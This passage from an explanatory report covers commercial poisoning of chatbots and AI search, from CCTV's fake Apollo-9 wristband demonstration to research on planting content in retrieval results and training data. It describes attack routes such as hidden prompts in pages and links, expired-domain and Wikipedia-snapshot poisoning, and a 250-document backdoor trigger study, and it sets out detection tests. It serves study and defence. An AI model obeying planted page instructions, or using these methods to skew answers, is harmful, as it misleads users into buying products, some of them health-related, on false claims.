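# Commercial data poisoning of chatbots and AI search: how planted web content changes answers, and how to detect it

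## How web pages reach a chatbot's answer and why sellers try to influence it

Commercial data poisoning is the practice of placing distorted content on the web so that chatbots and AI search products name, cite or recommend a seller's goods. It is possible because many of these products no longer rely only on what the language model learned in training. They fetch web pages for each question, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a product that uses it is an AI search system. Anyone who can publish a page that the system fetches can add text to the model's input. This has given rise to a trade called generative engine optimization (GEO), some of it honest marketing, in which people edit or place web content so that AI search systems cite it or mention its subject more often.

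### A wristband that did not exist

On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual consumer-rights gala to show how the dishonest kind works. According to CCTV's own text, reposted by Huanqiu as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, an industry insider helping the reporters invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 and entered its made-up specifications into a commercial GEO program. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake customer feedback and a forged score that ranked the band first in its industry. It then posted two of them to the insider's existing accounts on self-publishing platforms. Two hours later, the insider asked one assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. Using an article posted that morning as its source, the assistant repeated the claims of "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life" and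 concluded that the band would suit older people.

Over three days the insider published eleven more pieces, eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. This time the question was a request for a good smart health band, with no product named, and two assistants put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

Getting a chatbot to repeat planted claims about a product is much easier when the user asks about it by name than when the user asks about the category. A search for the Apollo-9 by name finds almost nothing except the planted pages (a "data void"), while a search for health bands in general also finds pages about real ones. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when asked by name, but mentioned them in response to only 3.32% of general questions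 about the category. Some news coverage confused the two kinds of question. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) says two models recommended the band "within hours", but in CCTV's account that timing applies to the question that named the band, and the recommendations came after the three-day campaign.

Jungco (2026) points out in *China Probe* that CCTV did not name the assistants. ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. According to Cheng, Alibaba said the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model was not affected. Even if that is true, a planted page could still change Qwen's answers, because it only has to change what the model reads.

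Nobody had ever made an Apollo-9, so any assistant that described one with those specifications almost certainly got them from the planted articles, and the test needs no "before" measurement. But CCTV did not report how many assistants the insider tried or how often, so the demonstration gives no success rate. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) adds that the segment was part of a coordinated state-media campaign that warned about "AI poisoning" alongside hostile ideology. That is a reason to discount the segment's alarm more than its result, because a newspaper had reported much the same result five weeks earlier. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) describes a test in which a reporter invented a smart cup whose name puns on the Chinese for "all fake". Several assistants recommended it within hours, and the answers included a false reference price.

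### From question to answer

Suppose a woman asks an AI search system which health band to buy for her 70-year-old father. The system first determines whether to search the web, and often it does not. In one audit that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT answered 57.8% of repeated prompts without a web search. When a system skips the search, its answer comes from what the model learned in training, so a page published last week cannot affect it.

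If the system does search, a model rewrites her question into several shorter queries, perhaps one about bands for older people and another about the accuracy of heart-rate sensors. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes this step in an early account of the pipeline. This step already favours well-known brands. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that brands the model knew from training appeared in the system's own search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands.

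The queries go to an index, a stored collection of pages that crawlers gathered earlier. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two passes over it. A simple match, on keywords for example, first selects a manageable set of candidates. A component called the reranker then orders them by a finer comparison of meaning and keeps the best few. The model reads those pages, writes the answer and attaches links to its sentences. Those links are not fully reliable. In an early audit of four systems, which Martinez also cites, only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

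An outsider cannot edit the woman's question or the reranker's settings, but still has several ways in:

- **The index.** Publishing a page on a site that crawlers visit makes it a candidate.
- **Search and reranking.** Wording that resembles the queries people are likely to ask lifts the page through both passes. Wen and colleagues call such text a "retrieval booster".
- **Reading.** Once the page is in front of the model, its claims can alter how the answer describes and ranks a product. A page can also carry commands addressed to the model, which is indirect prompt injection. China Media Project describes the Chinese practice as embedding hidden instructions, but in CCTV's account the Apollo-9 articles merely posed as evidence.
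- **The user's prompt.** Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links whose hidden prompts steered assistants toward particular companies. This route needs no search.

Changes that help a page at one stage can hurt it at another. Martinez reports an experiment called SAGEO Arena, which ran rewritten pages through retrieval, reranking and answering over 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text cut the pages' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9%, their presence in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and their final citations by 6%. Even a very persuasive page can fail to be retrieved. *What Drives AI Citations?* likewise concludes that being retrieved matters more than anything on the page. Anyone investigating a suspicious answer therefore needs to find out early whether the system fetched the suspect page.

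Web pages can also influence answers through training. Developers train their models on huge amounts of web text, and a distorted page in that collection can shape what a model later produces, without a search or a link to follow. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology insists that training and retrieval be kept separate. Lian compares the retrieval route to handing the model a doctored reference room, and says that "brainwashing", a popular word in the trade, belongs in quotation marks. The Apollo-9 case fits retrieval, because the answer drew on the new article and changed within two hours, much faster than developers normally retrain a model. There are experiments on training poisoning, but they address a different question from CCTV's.

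### Exposure, citation, mention, endorsement

"The AI was manipulated" can refer to at least four different events. A hypothetical firm called Tarn makes a health band and publishes a page explaining how heart-rate sensors work.

*Exposure* means that the content reaches the model, as when Tarn's page is among the few it reads for the question about the father. The answer may use none of it. *Citation* means that the answer links to the page, perhaps to support a remark that sensors work badly on cold hands, without mentioning Tarn's product. *Mention* means that the answer names the product, and it can be unflattering ("Tarn also sells a band, but no independent laboratory has tested it"). *Endorsement* means that the answer tells the woman to buy the Tarn band.

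Each can happen without the next, and they need not come in order. An answer can endorse Tarn without a link, because the brand was in the model's training data or on someone else's site that the chatbot retrieved. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports examples from 160 ChatGPT runs, with 16 prompts run ten times each. Four prompts never produced a citation. In those 40 runs, ChatGPT named one competitor 30 times and another 28 times, but never the organisation under study. For a different prompt, that organisation had a dedicated page ranking in Bing's results, but ChatGPT left it out of all ten answers. Brand associations learned in training would explain the pattern, though the data cannot prove it.

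The gap between naming and linking also depends on the product. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) examined answers that had used search and named a brand with a known website. Depending on the sector, GPT cited that website in 32–64% of them, Perplexity in 15–80% and Gemini in 3–28%. A monitoring tool that counts links to a company's own site would therefore miss most of the Gemini answers that name the company. It would also miss placements, which are promotional articles published on third-party sites for a client and presented as ordinary content. One study cited in *Who Gets Named* (2026) found that 85.7% of the addresses a search-using model cited when discussing a brand belonged to third parties.

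For citation, Martinez writes the chain as a product of probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \Pr(\text{search}) \times \Pr(\text{fetched} \mid \text{search}) \times \Pr(\text{cited} \mid \text{fetched, search})$$

The audit's figure for ChatGPT implies that it searches in about 42% of runs. If it fetches Tarn's page in a tenth of those runs and cites the page 60% of the times it fetches it, an agency could truthfully advertise a 60% citation rate, even though the page appears in only about 2.5% of all answers.

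### Where GEO came from

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term in November 2023 and presented the work at KDD 2024, a data-mining conference. They meant it to help website owners, who stood to lose visitors once search products began answering questions directly. Marketers have quoted the headline number from their experiment ever since.

The researchers assembled 10,000 queries, ran their main tests on a held-out thousand, and gave the top five Google results for each to GPT-3.5-turbo, a model of that period, which wrote a cited answer. They picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways: adding statistics, quotations or source citations; making the prose more fluent, simpler or more authoritative; putting in technical terms, unusual words or extra keywords from the query. Then they compared the answers. Their main measure gives each source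 *c* credit for the words in the sentences that cite it, with less credit for later sentences:

$$\text{Imp}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

Here |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer, *S<sub>c</sub>* is the set of sentences citing the source and *S<sub>r</sub>* is the whole answer. |*S*| sets how quickly credit decreases for later sentences. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that those of the five sources added up to 100%.

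An unedited page scored 19.3, about one fifth, as expected. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the well-known "up to 40%" figure. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2, and citing sources raised it to 24.6. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered the score to 17.7. In a smaller trial on Perplexity, a commercial AI search system, adding quotations raised the same measure by about a fifth.

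The 40% figure measures the increase in a page's share of an answer when the model was already reading that page. As Martinez stresses, it does not measure whether a system would find the page or whether anyone would click on it. In the Perplexity test, too, the researchers uploaded the texts as files. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticises the paper for giving no confidence intervals, and reports intervals 5 to 7 percentage points wide for the citation shares of sites in OpenAI's SearchGPT. The criticism is slightly harsh on the original experiment, since the paper's appendix gives margins of around one point or less, but it is fair to anyone who applies the 40% to a live product.

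Later tests have had mixed results. In the C-SEO Bench benchmark, which Martinez reviews, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area brought a significant gain. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published one plain version and five rewrites of a page for each of 80 fictional brands, then asked current systems to rank the six. The 2023 statistics edit beat the plain text on ChatGPT running GPT-6, with an average rank of 3.18 against 5.28, and on Grok and Gemini. It lost heavily to a newer method that repeatedly revises a text based on the rankings it receives. The newer method took first place for 66% to 76% of brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the same texts without web access, ranked the plain versions first on average and the newer method's versions last. Kong and colleagues gave the three live systems the page addresses, so this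 test also leaves out retrieval.

### The same edit, honest or not

Kong and colleagues also checked the rewritten product descriptions against the specifications. All 80 descriptions made with the statistics edit contained numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Under the released prompt for that edit, the statistics should be compelling and may be hypothetical. In one of its showcase examples, the 2023 paper also credits a 65.5% gain in visibility to an inserted, unsourced clause about a "staggering 70% increase" in robots' involvement in work.

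Adding a number to a page is still legitimate in itself. Suppose a page about the Tarn band reports that 400 people wore it and its pulse readings came within three beats of a chest strap. If Tarn ran that trial and publishes the result under its own name, this is honest optimization. If the trial is real but the page is a paid article presented as an independent review, it is undisclosed promotion. If there was no trial, the claim is fabricated. The wording is the same in all three cases, so a detector that examines only the wording can't tell them apart.

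Martinez proposes four tests for telling legitimate edits from manipulation: whether the facts and qualifications stay true; whether someone can verify the statistics, reviews and references; whether the page informs the reader instead of giving the model hidden commands; and whether it discloses its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly. Only the hidden commands are likely to be detectable from the page alone. The other tests require product records, the original trial or knowledge of who paid.

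People also disagree about where poisoning begins. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who spoke to Beijing Youth Daily, counts content as poisoning only if it contains untrue information, whether false praise or false attacks. On that view a truthful but unlabelled advertisement is not poison, though it fails Martinez's disclosure test. Fu's narrower definition is more practical for an investigator. Retrieval poisoning and training poisoning both involve distorted content, while a hidden sponsor is a separate finding that needs its own evidence and may break different rules. The two overlap when the concealment itself creates a false impression, as when one client's articles pass for several independent reviews.

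### Who gains and who loses

The client gains a place in answers that many shoppers now consult. Wen and colleagues cite a Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom used AI to discover products or for similar tasks. This appeals most to firms that cannot win attention in other ways. Beijing Youth Daily reports that the keen buyers are small and new brands, and makers of health products, therapy devices, functional appliances and cosmetics, which have high margins and immature industry standards.

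Agencies gain most reliably, because they largely define success themselves. According to Beijing Youth Daily, a job usually counts as basically delivered if an assistant didn't mention the brand before the work and does afterwards. Answers vary from run to run, so a single before-and-after comparison can show a change that happened by chance. One agency made the sales claim to CCTV's reporters that it could reach the top three on any platform. It also said that weekly updates to the assistants made continuous publishing necessary, which, if true, means clients have to keep paying. Sites that publish the articles for a fee also make money.

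Chatbot recommendations often name only a few brands, so promoting one can push out another, and some companies attack their rivals directly. In Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, the operator of the software behind the Apollo-9 says phone brands compete for five places in an answer, or ten at most. A company that can't move up the list can spend a few million yuan smearing those above it. The operator adds that clients want everyone else to stop poisoning while they continue. The practice has also spread beyond shopping. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that listed companies, their public-relations firms and vendors now meet before earnings releases to shape the answers chatbots give investors, by burying bad coverage and planting damaging material about competitors.

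Platforms lose trust, on which their business largely depends. Some major Chinese chatbots began labelling commercial content more clearly after the broadcast, according to the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. But the trade continued, and Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the exposure had brought it more attention and that agencies had switched to politer phrases such as "source management".

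The buyer loses money on a bad product without having had the chance to notice the advertising. A page of search results separates sponsored links from the rest and encourages people to open several. An AI search system instead returns a single paragraph in a confident tone. If the product is a blood-pressure monitor or a therapy device, believing that paragraph may harm the buyer's health as well as waste their money.

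## Telling whether a distortion comes from training data or from retrieved pages

A false claim in a chatbot's answer can look the same whether it came from training data or from a page retrieved for that answer. Investigators need to identify the source because the remedies differ. A search provider can drop a bad page from its index, and later answers will no longer draw on it, but a claim learned in training can persist until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

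### How a web page becomes training data

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning it learns from example conversations, and in preference optimization it learns from pairs of answers labeled to show which is better.

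Most planted text never reaches pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost when the text is planted in comments under other people's web pages. To avoid spamming real sites, they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, then ran the copies through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

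The first step is the crawl. Common Crawl, whose web archive supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents, saves each page's raw code without running its scripts. That code usually includes comments but not automated advertisements, which scripts load later, so the researchers concluded that such ads aren't a viable way to poison text models. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment system. Next, software extracts the readable text and removes menus and other clutter. In this step, 71.9% of the planted comments were kept.

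Filtering did the most damage. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. A language check passed 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores quality passed 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying the stages gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. This is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen crawled page puts text into the corpus. Most of those attempts fail because the page has nowhere to comment. Once a comment is on a page, the chance is about 4%. The filters judge whole documents, so a planted comment largely shares the fate of the page around it.

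Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference here because every comment was on a different page. It should work better against an agency that posts one article unchanged on fifty sites than against one whose software rewords each copy. Some developers also have a model rewrite crawled text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, which are what a seller would care about.

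These rates come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The rates also don't apply to a promotional article, which fills a whole page and has to pass the quality classifier by itself.

### Early attacks on datasets

Before 2023, poisoning researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could alter one in practice and described two ways to do it.

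One attack exploits image datasets that list web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the pictures. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60. The other attack uses Wikipedia, which developers download as periodic snapshots. An edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in it even if volunteers undo the edit minutes later. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia and between 0.95% and 25.3% of other language editions, but conceded that account bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below that. They made no edits and poisoned no data. They also searched two of the image datasets and found no signs that anyone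 had already used expired domains this way.

Six of the ten datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader check that a file hasn't changed since the dataset was made. This check also rejects many harmless files. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the others. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

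Wikipedia has also become a smaller target. In 2024 it made up 4.3% of the data behind an earlier open model, so timed edits could in theory have affected about 0.27% of that corpus. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The drop is less steep than it looks, because 4.3% is a share of the data and 0.067% is a share of documents, but ordinary web pages now matter far more to anyone trying to get text into a corpus.

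As with the expired domains, the page now at an address may not be the one a crawler collected, so investigators need to examine the archived copy.

### Instilling a product preference

Text can enter a training corpus without changing what a chatbot recommends. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text changes recommendations. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. For each of 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, they picked one at random to promote. The poison consisted of short dialogues in which a user asked which product was better in some respect and the assistant always chose the promoted one.

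The researchers trained on 40 questions per pair and kept 10 for testing. A model counted as biased on a pair if it gave a higher probability to a sentence preferring the favourite than to a matching sentence preferring the rival. The poisoned models were biased toward the favourites, even after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. The bias didn't require a secret phrase, so it would affect anyone who asked about the pair.

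The dose was very large, though. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, drawn from about 4,000 dialogues (the experiment also planted 50 false factual comparisons). That is 25,000 tokens per dialogue, and each dialogue was only a sentence or two long, so the models must have been trained on each one hundreds of times. The researchers put the poison straight into the training set, where deduplication could not remove the repeats. They tried smaller doses only for a different attack, which makes a model produce gibberish. The test also forced a choice between two established brands, which is very different from a chatbot mentioning a little-known health band unprompted.

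Graf and colleagues repeated the test with three of the same pairs, including Citroën and Renault, and found that the effect persisted much less. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. Without poison, its base version preferred the favourite in 52.5% of comparisons, close to chance. This rose to 71.5% with 0.1% poison and 63.7% with 0.001%. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the two poisoned versions fell to 54.0% and 53.6%, against 51.3% for the clean one. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels to make the planted text look more natural, the poison had no remaining effect on that model after fine-tuning.

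It is hard to say which result a commercial developer should expect. Zhang and colleagues used bigger models and fuller post-training than Graf and colleagues did. In Graf and colleagues' results, less of the effect survived fine-tuning in larger models. That would be reassuring if the trend continued, but commercial models are far larger than any in either experiment.

### Poison share or number of documents

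Both experiments set the dose as a share of the training data. If poisoning depends on that share, an attacker must plant more text to poison a larger corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, undermined that assumption. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

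The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents.

To compare the two ways of stating a dose, let *T* be the number of tokens in the corpus, *s* the poison share and *L* the average length of a poisoned document. The number of documents is then

$$n = \frac{sT}{L}$$

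Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. In a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or nearly six million documents of that length.

| Corpus | Documents at 0.1% | Documents at 0.001% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 59,500 | 595 | 0.00042% |
| 260 billion tokens (Souly and colleagues, largest model) | 155,000 | 1,550 | 0.00016% |
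| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 5.95 million | 59,500 | 0.0000042% |

If poisoning depends on the planted documents' share of the training data, a seller would need to publish an impossible volume of articles to influence the largest model. A modest campaign might be enough if only the number of documents matters, provided they survive filtering.

The gibberish test by Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 articles can make a chatbot recommend a product. Its trigger phrase occurs almost nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas many pages relevant to a question about health bands praise other brands. Any nonsense also counts as success in the test, while planting a preference requires changing one particular judgement. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training either. In a related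 experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly wore the effect away. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

The objection about competing text is weaker in a data void, where a few hundred planted pages might supply nearly everything a model learns about a name. The fixed count may therefore apply better to questions that name an obscure product than to requests for a recommendation, but no experiment here has tested this.

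Graf and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on whether the amount of poisoned text, rather than its share of the training data, matters for preferences too. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 0.01% share in their 65-million-parameter model is about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and a 0.001% share in their 709-million-parameter model is about 284,000. The shares differ tenfold, yet the base models' preferences moved by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. The match is looser at around half a million tokens, where two models moved by 16.0 and 11.2 points, and the models differ in size as well as in poison share. This suggests that the amount of poisoned text accounts for much of the effect in a base model. Half a million tokens is only about 300 of Souly and colleagues' documents, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning cut the effect of that amount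 to 2.3 points.

### Preferences that nobody planted

A chatbot can favour a brand with search switched off without having been poisoned. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models typically answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but typically chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

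To find out where this comes from, Parikh used three open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. The base models already associated the recommended brands with sentences that give advice. Supervised fine-tuning mostly did not change the choice. Preference optimization then raised the probability of the picked brand, relative to the named one, by 11, 16 and 24 points in the three models. Yet the preference data contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one model, Parikh's search found the picked brand in three of the preferred answers and one of the rejected ones. Parikh suspects that the shift came from the other AI models used to rate the answers. One of the three models learned from GPT-4o's ratings, and its choices moved 8 points toward the brands that a current version of GPT-4o recommends. A new release can therefore start favouring a brand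 without anyone having published web content about that kind of product.

A brand's fame also affects how often models name it. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, an audit of 19,200 answers, a brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off, and 0.89 more with search on. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that a model recalls names in proportion to how often they occurred in its training text, and so recalls obscure ones poorly. An obscure brand that a model recommends without search is therefore more suspicious than a famous one, though how much more depends on the model. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that, with search off, ChatGPT's model named the vendors being tracked for 2–16% of questions about a niche kind of business software, and Gemini's for 60–96%.

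### Testing a suspect answer

Suppose an assistant says that the Tarn band came first in a hospital trial that never took place, and an investigator finds a web page making the same claim. Four comparisons can help show whether the claim came from training data or from a retrieved page, but none is conclusive alone.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The claim appears only when the system has searched | A retrieved page supplied it | Which page, and whether someone planted it |
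| The claim also appears without a search | The model can produce it unaided | Whether it came from planted text, honest but mistaken text, or the model's own invention |
| A model released before the page existed makes the claim without searching | The page is not the origin | Whether an earlier page was |
| The page went online after the model's last training data | The model did not learn the claim from that page | Whether it learned it from an older copy |
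| Without a search, the model produces an odd phrase found only on that page and its copies | The model trained on one of them | Whether this changed its recommendations |

An investigator first saves the answer, the date, the model version, the search queries and the pages returned. Lian Yunbo, who urged that training and retrieval be kept apart, told Beijing Youth Daily that an answer skewed today may be back to normal tomorrow, which makes evidence hard to collect and reproduce. The investigator then asks the same question many times in fresh sessions, half with search available and half without.

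One run of each is far too few. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that when ChatGPT was asked the same question twice on one day, its search queries overlapped by 2.7% and the pages it cited overlapped by 15%. If a false claim appears in a fifth of answers, ten independent runs will miss it about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>), and thirty runs will miss it about 0.1% of the time.

Chatbots can answer from memory even when search is switched on. *The Popular Get More Popular* reports that, with search on, GPT searched in 98% of runs but Gemini in only 44%. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for questions in all 42 categories and used it for none. An investigator should therefore sort answers by whether the system searched, which developer interfaces often record, rather than by whether search was on. Otherwise, an answer Gemini gave from memory could be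 mistaken for one based on a retrieved page.

Even when a model searches the web, its answer mixes training data with retrieved pages, because models put brands they learned in training into their search queries. For travel questions in the same audit, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT mentioned were already in its first query, compared with 7% of the least popular. A link therefore doesn't prove that the brand name came from retrieval. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user had not named had no cited page naming them. But those names did not necessarily come from training data. Wang Sheng, a copyright executive at People's Daily Online, told Beijing Youth Daily that the references a user sees may not include every source that shaped the answer. If investigators can get the full list of retrieved pages, it is better evidence than the links.

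If the claim seems to depend on search, a test can identify the page responsible. The investigator gives the saved pages to the same model with search off, first with the suspect page and then without it, and repeats both versions with the pages in different orders. Order matters because, in *What Drives AI Citations?*, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. If the hospital trial disappears from the answers whenever the Tarn page is removed, that page was responsible under test conditions. The public chatbot may run a different model or add its own instructions, so the test can't quite prove that the page caused the original answer.

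Comparing model releases with search off shows when a claim entered the model's memory, but it may not reveal why, because developers change many things between releases. Parikh's results show that preference optimization alone can change which brand a model favours. With an open model, the investigator can test the copy from each training stage. If the base model already repeats a false claim about a hospital trial, the claim came from pretraining or the model guessed it. A preference that first appears after preference optimization probably has little to do with web pages about the product.

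Finding no distortion in one model version is only weak evidence that the next version has none. *Layer of Truth* (2025), an experiment that fed false facts to models during continued pretraining, found that their answers held steady for long stretches and then flipped abruptly. Two versions with only slightly different exposure to a campaign could therefore give different answers.

**Dates and the training cutoff.** Developers often state a cutoff, the date after which their pretraining data contains little or nothing. Comparing a page's date with the cutoff is more useful for ruling out training as the source of a distortion than for confirming it, because a model can't have learned from a page published after all its training data. Either date can mislead, though, since publishers can backdate articles and the examples used in post-training may be newer than the stated cutoff. An archived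 copy shows that a page existed by the date it was archived, but the page may be older. Even a page from before the cutoff may have been filtered out of the training data, as most of the comment pages in Graf and colleagues' test were.

The Apollo-9 articles credited the band with "quantum entanglement sensing", a phrase no honest reviewer would come up with. If a model produced the phrase with search off when asked only how the band measures a pulse, it probably came from training data. This test works only if the question doesn't contain the phrase or hint at it. The investigator should also ask about a few invented bands, since a model prone to grand technical language may use the phrase for all of them. If the phrase doesn't appear, that is only weak evidence that the articles weren't in the training data, because a model can learn a claim without its wording, especially if the developer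 had the page rewritten before training. Researchers can also plant their own markers, though these have so far been more useful for tracing retrieval.

None of the commercial campaigns described by CCTV, Beijing Youth Daily or the research groups in this section is documented to have worked through a model's training data. The product preferences produced by planted training text appeared only in the researchers' own experiments. Campaigns that worked this way could have gone undetected, because only the developer of a closed model can check whether a given page was in its training data. Anyone can search an open corpus such as Dolma 3, but a match would show only that the page was there. To show that the page changed the model's answers, someone would have to train a comparable model without it.

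An article that an agency places today for retrieval may also end up in next year's training data. Lian warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which later models retrieve and train on mass-produced articles until copies of one source look like agreement among many. An investigator who finds such an article now can save the text and ask the next release the same questions with search off, providing the before-and-after comparison missing from the cases so far.

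## Finding which cited sites anyone can post on, and testing whether posts get through

A planted article can change an answer through retrieval only if it is on a site that the AI search system uses as a source. Many of those sites, such as forums, wikis and self-publishing platforms, publish user-generated content (UGC), which ordinary account holders can post. In 2026 two research groups tested whether AI systems would use such posts. A team at Fudan University put invented material on real sites and waited for commercial chatbots to cite it. A team at Cornell Tech considered posting false material unethical, so they ran research agents in the laboratory and altered the search results before the agents read them.

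### Which sites the systems cite

In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search systems, once each (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). The questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, covered product recommendations, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 different domains.

A few sites received a large share of the citations. The 20 domains that Baidu's assistant Wenxin cited most made up 70.8% of its citations. DeepSeek's citations were the least concentrated, with 20.5% going to its top 20 domains. Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that Baidu owns, supplied a fifth of Wenxin's citations, while ChatGPT's top source, Wikipedia, supplied 3.2%. Some Chinese systems also cite their owners' sites more than other systems do. Doubao gave 25.9% of its citations to domains owned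 by its parent company, ByteDance, 13.5 times the share that other systems gave them.

Totals across all ten systems are less informative, because Grok alone produced more than a third of the citations. The systems' most-cited domains also differ. Liu and colleagues compared top-20 lists and found an average Jaccard overlap (shared domains divided by all distinct domains on the two lists) of 0.201, or about seven shared domains out of 20. An investigator therefore needs a separate list for each system, and a campaign that works on Doubao may never reach ChatGPT.

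Between six and ten of each system's ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users, with an average of 8.2. Among the top 20, the average was 12.7. These figures count the domains where an outsider could post. They don't measure how much of the cited material outsiders wrote, since a link to YouTube, for example, may lead to a broadcaster's channel.

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, had already made a similar estimate for political questions. They sorted publishers by how hard it would be to get content published under each one's name, which they called the content-injection barrier. Across 4,200 answers about politics in Japan and the United States, roughly 30% of citations went to sources that require only registration to post, though the answers followed those pages less closely than others. Official party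 websites accounted for 60–65% of citations in Japan and 25–45% in the United States, so the opportunity for outsiders to plant content varies a good deal by country, even within one subject.

### Trying to post

Mochizuki and colleagues inferred the barriers from the type of publisher, whereas Liu and colleagues tested them in April 2026. They tried to register three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms connected to heavily or widely cited domains, and published up to 20 harmless posts from every account that worked. Opening an account was easy or moderately easy on 19 platforms. Eighteen put posts online within minutes or with no visible review. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

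On other sites, getting an account was often easier than getting a post published. Toutiao, a ByteDance news platform and Doubao's most-cited source, requires more than 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article. Reddit requires only an email address to sign up, but new users then need "karma", a score earned from other users' votes, and its communities are strict about deleting posts. Yahoo takes articles only from partner media.

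These sign-up rules are barriers for a newcomer, but an agency with older accounts has already passed them, so they can make a site look safer than it is. When the Fudan researchers later paid a vendor for a small campaign, four of its 13 posts appeared on Toutiao.

### Planting markers

In a live test, researchers have to prove that an answer came from their post. Liu and colleagues did this with markers, invented details they could look for in the answers. They made up a "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks and gave it a fictitious institute, a report number and a 94.7% reduction in cavitation. Before publishing, they asked all ten systems about the topic and required the share that returned any specific factual claim to be below 0.05. With ten systems, one such answer would have made the share 0.1 and disqualified the topic. For subjects that people already discuss, they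 applied the same check to the markers.

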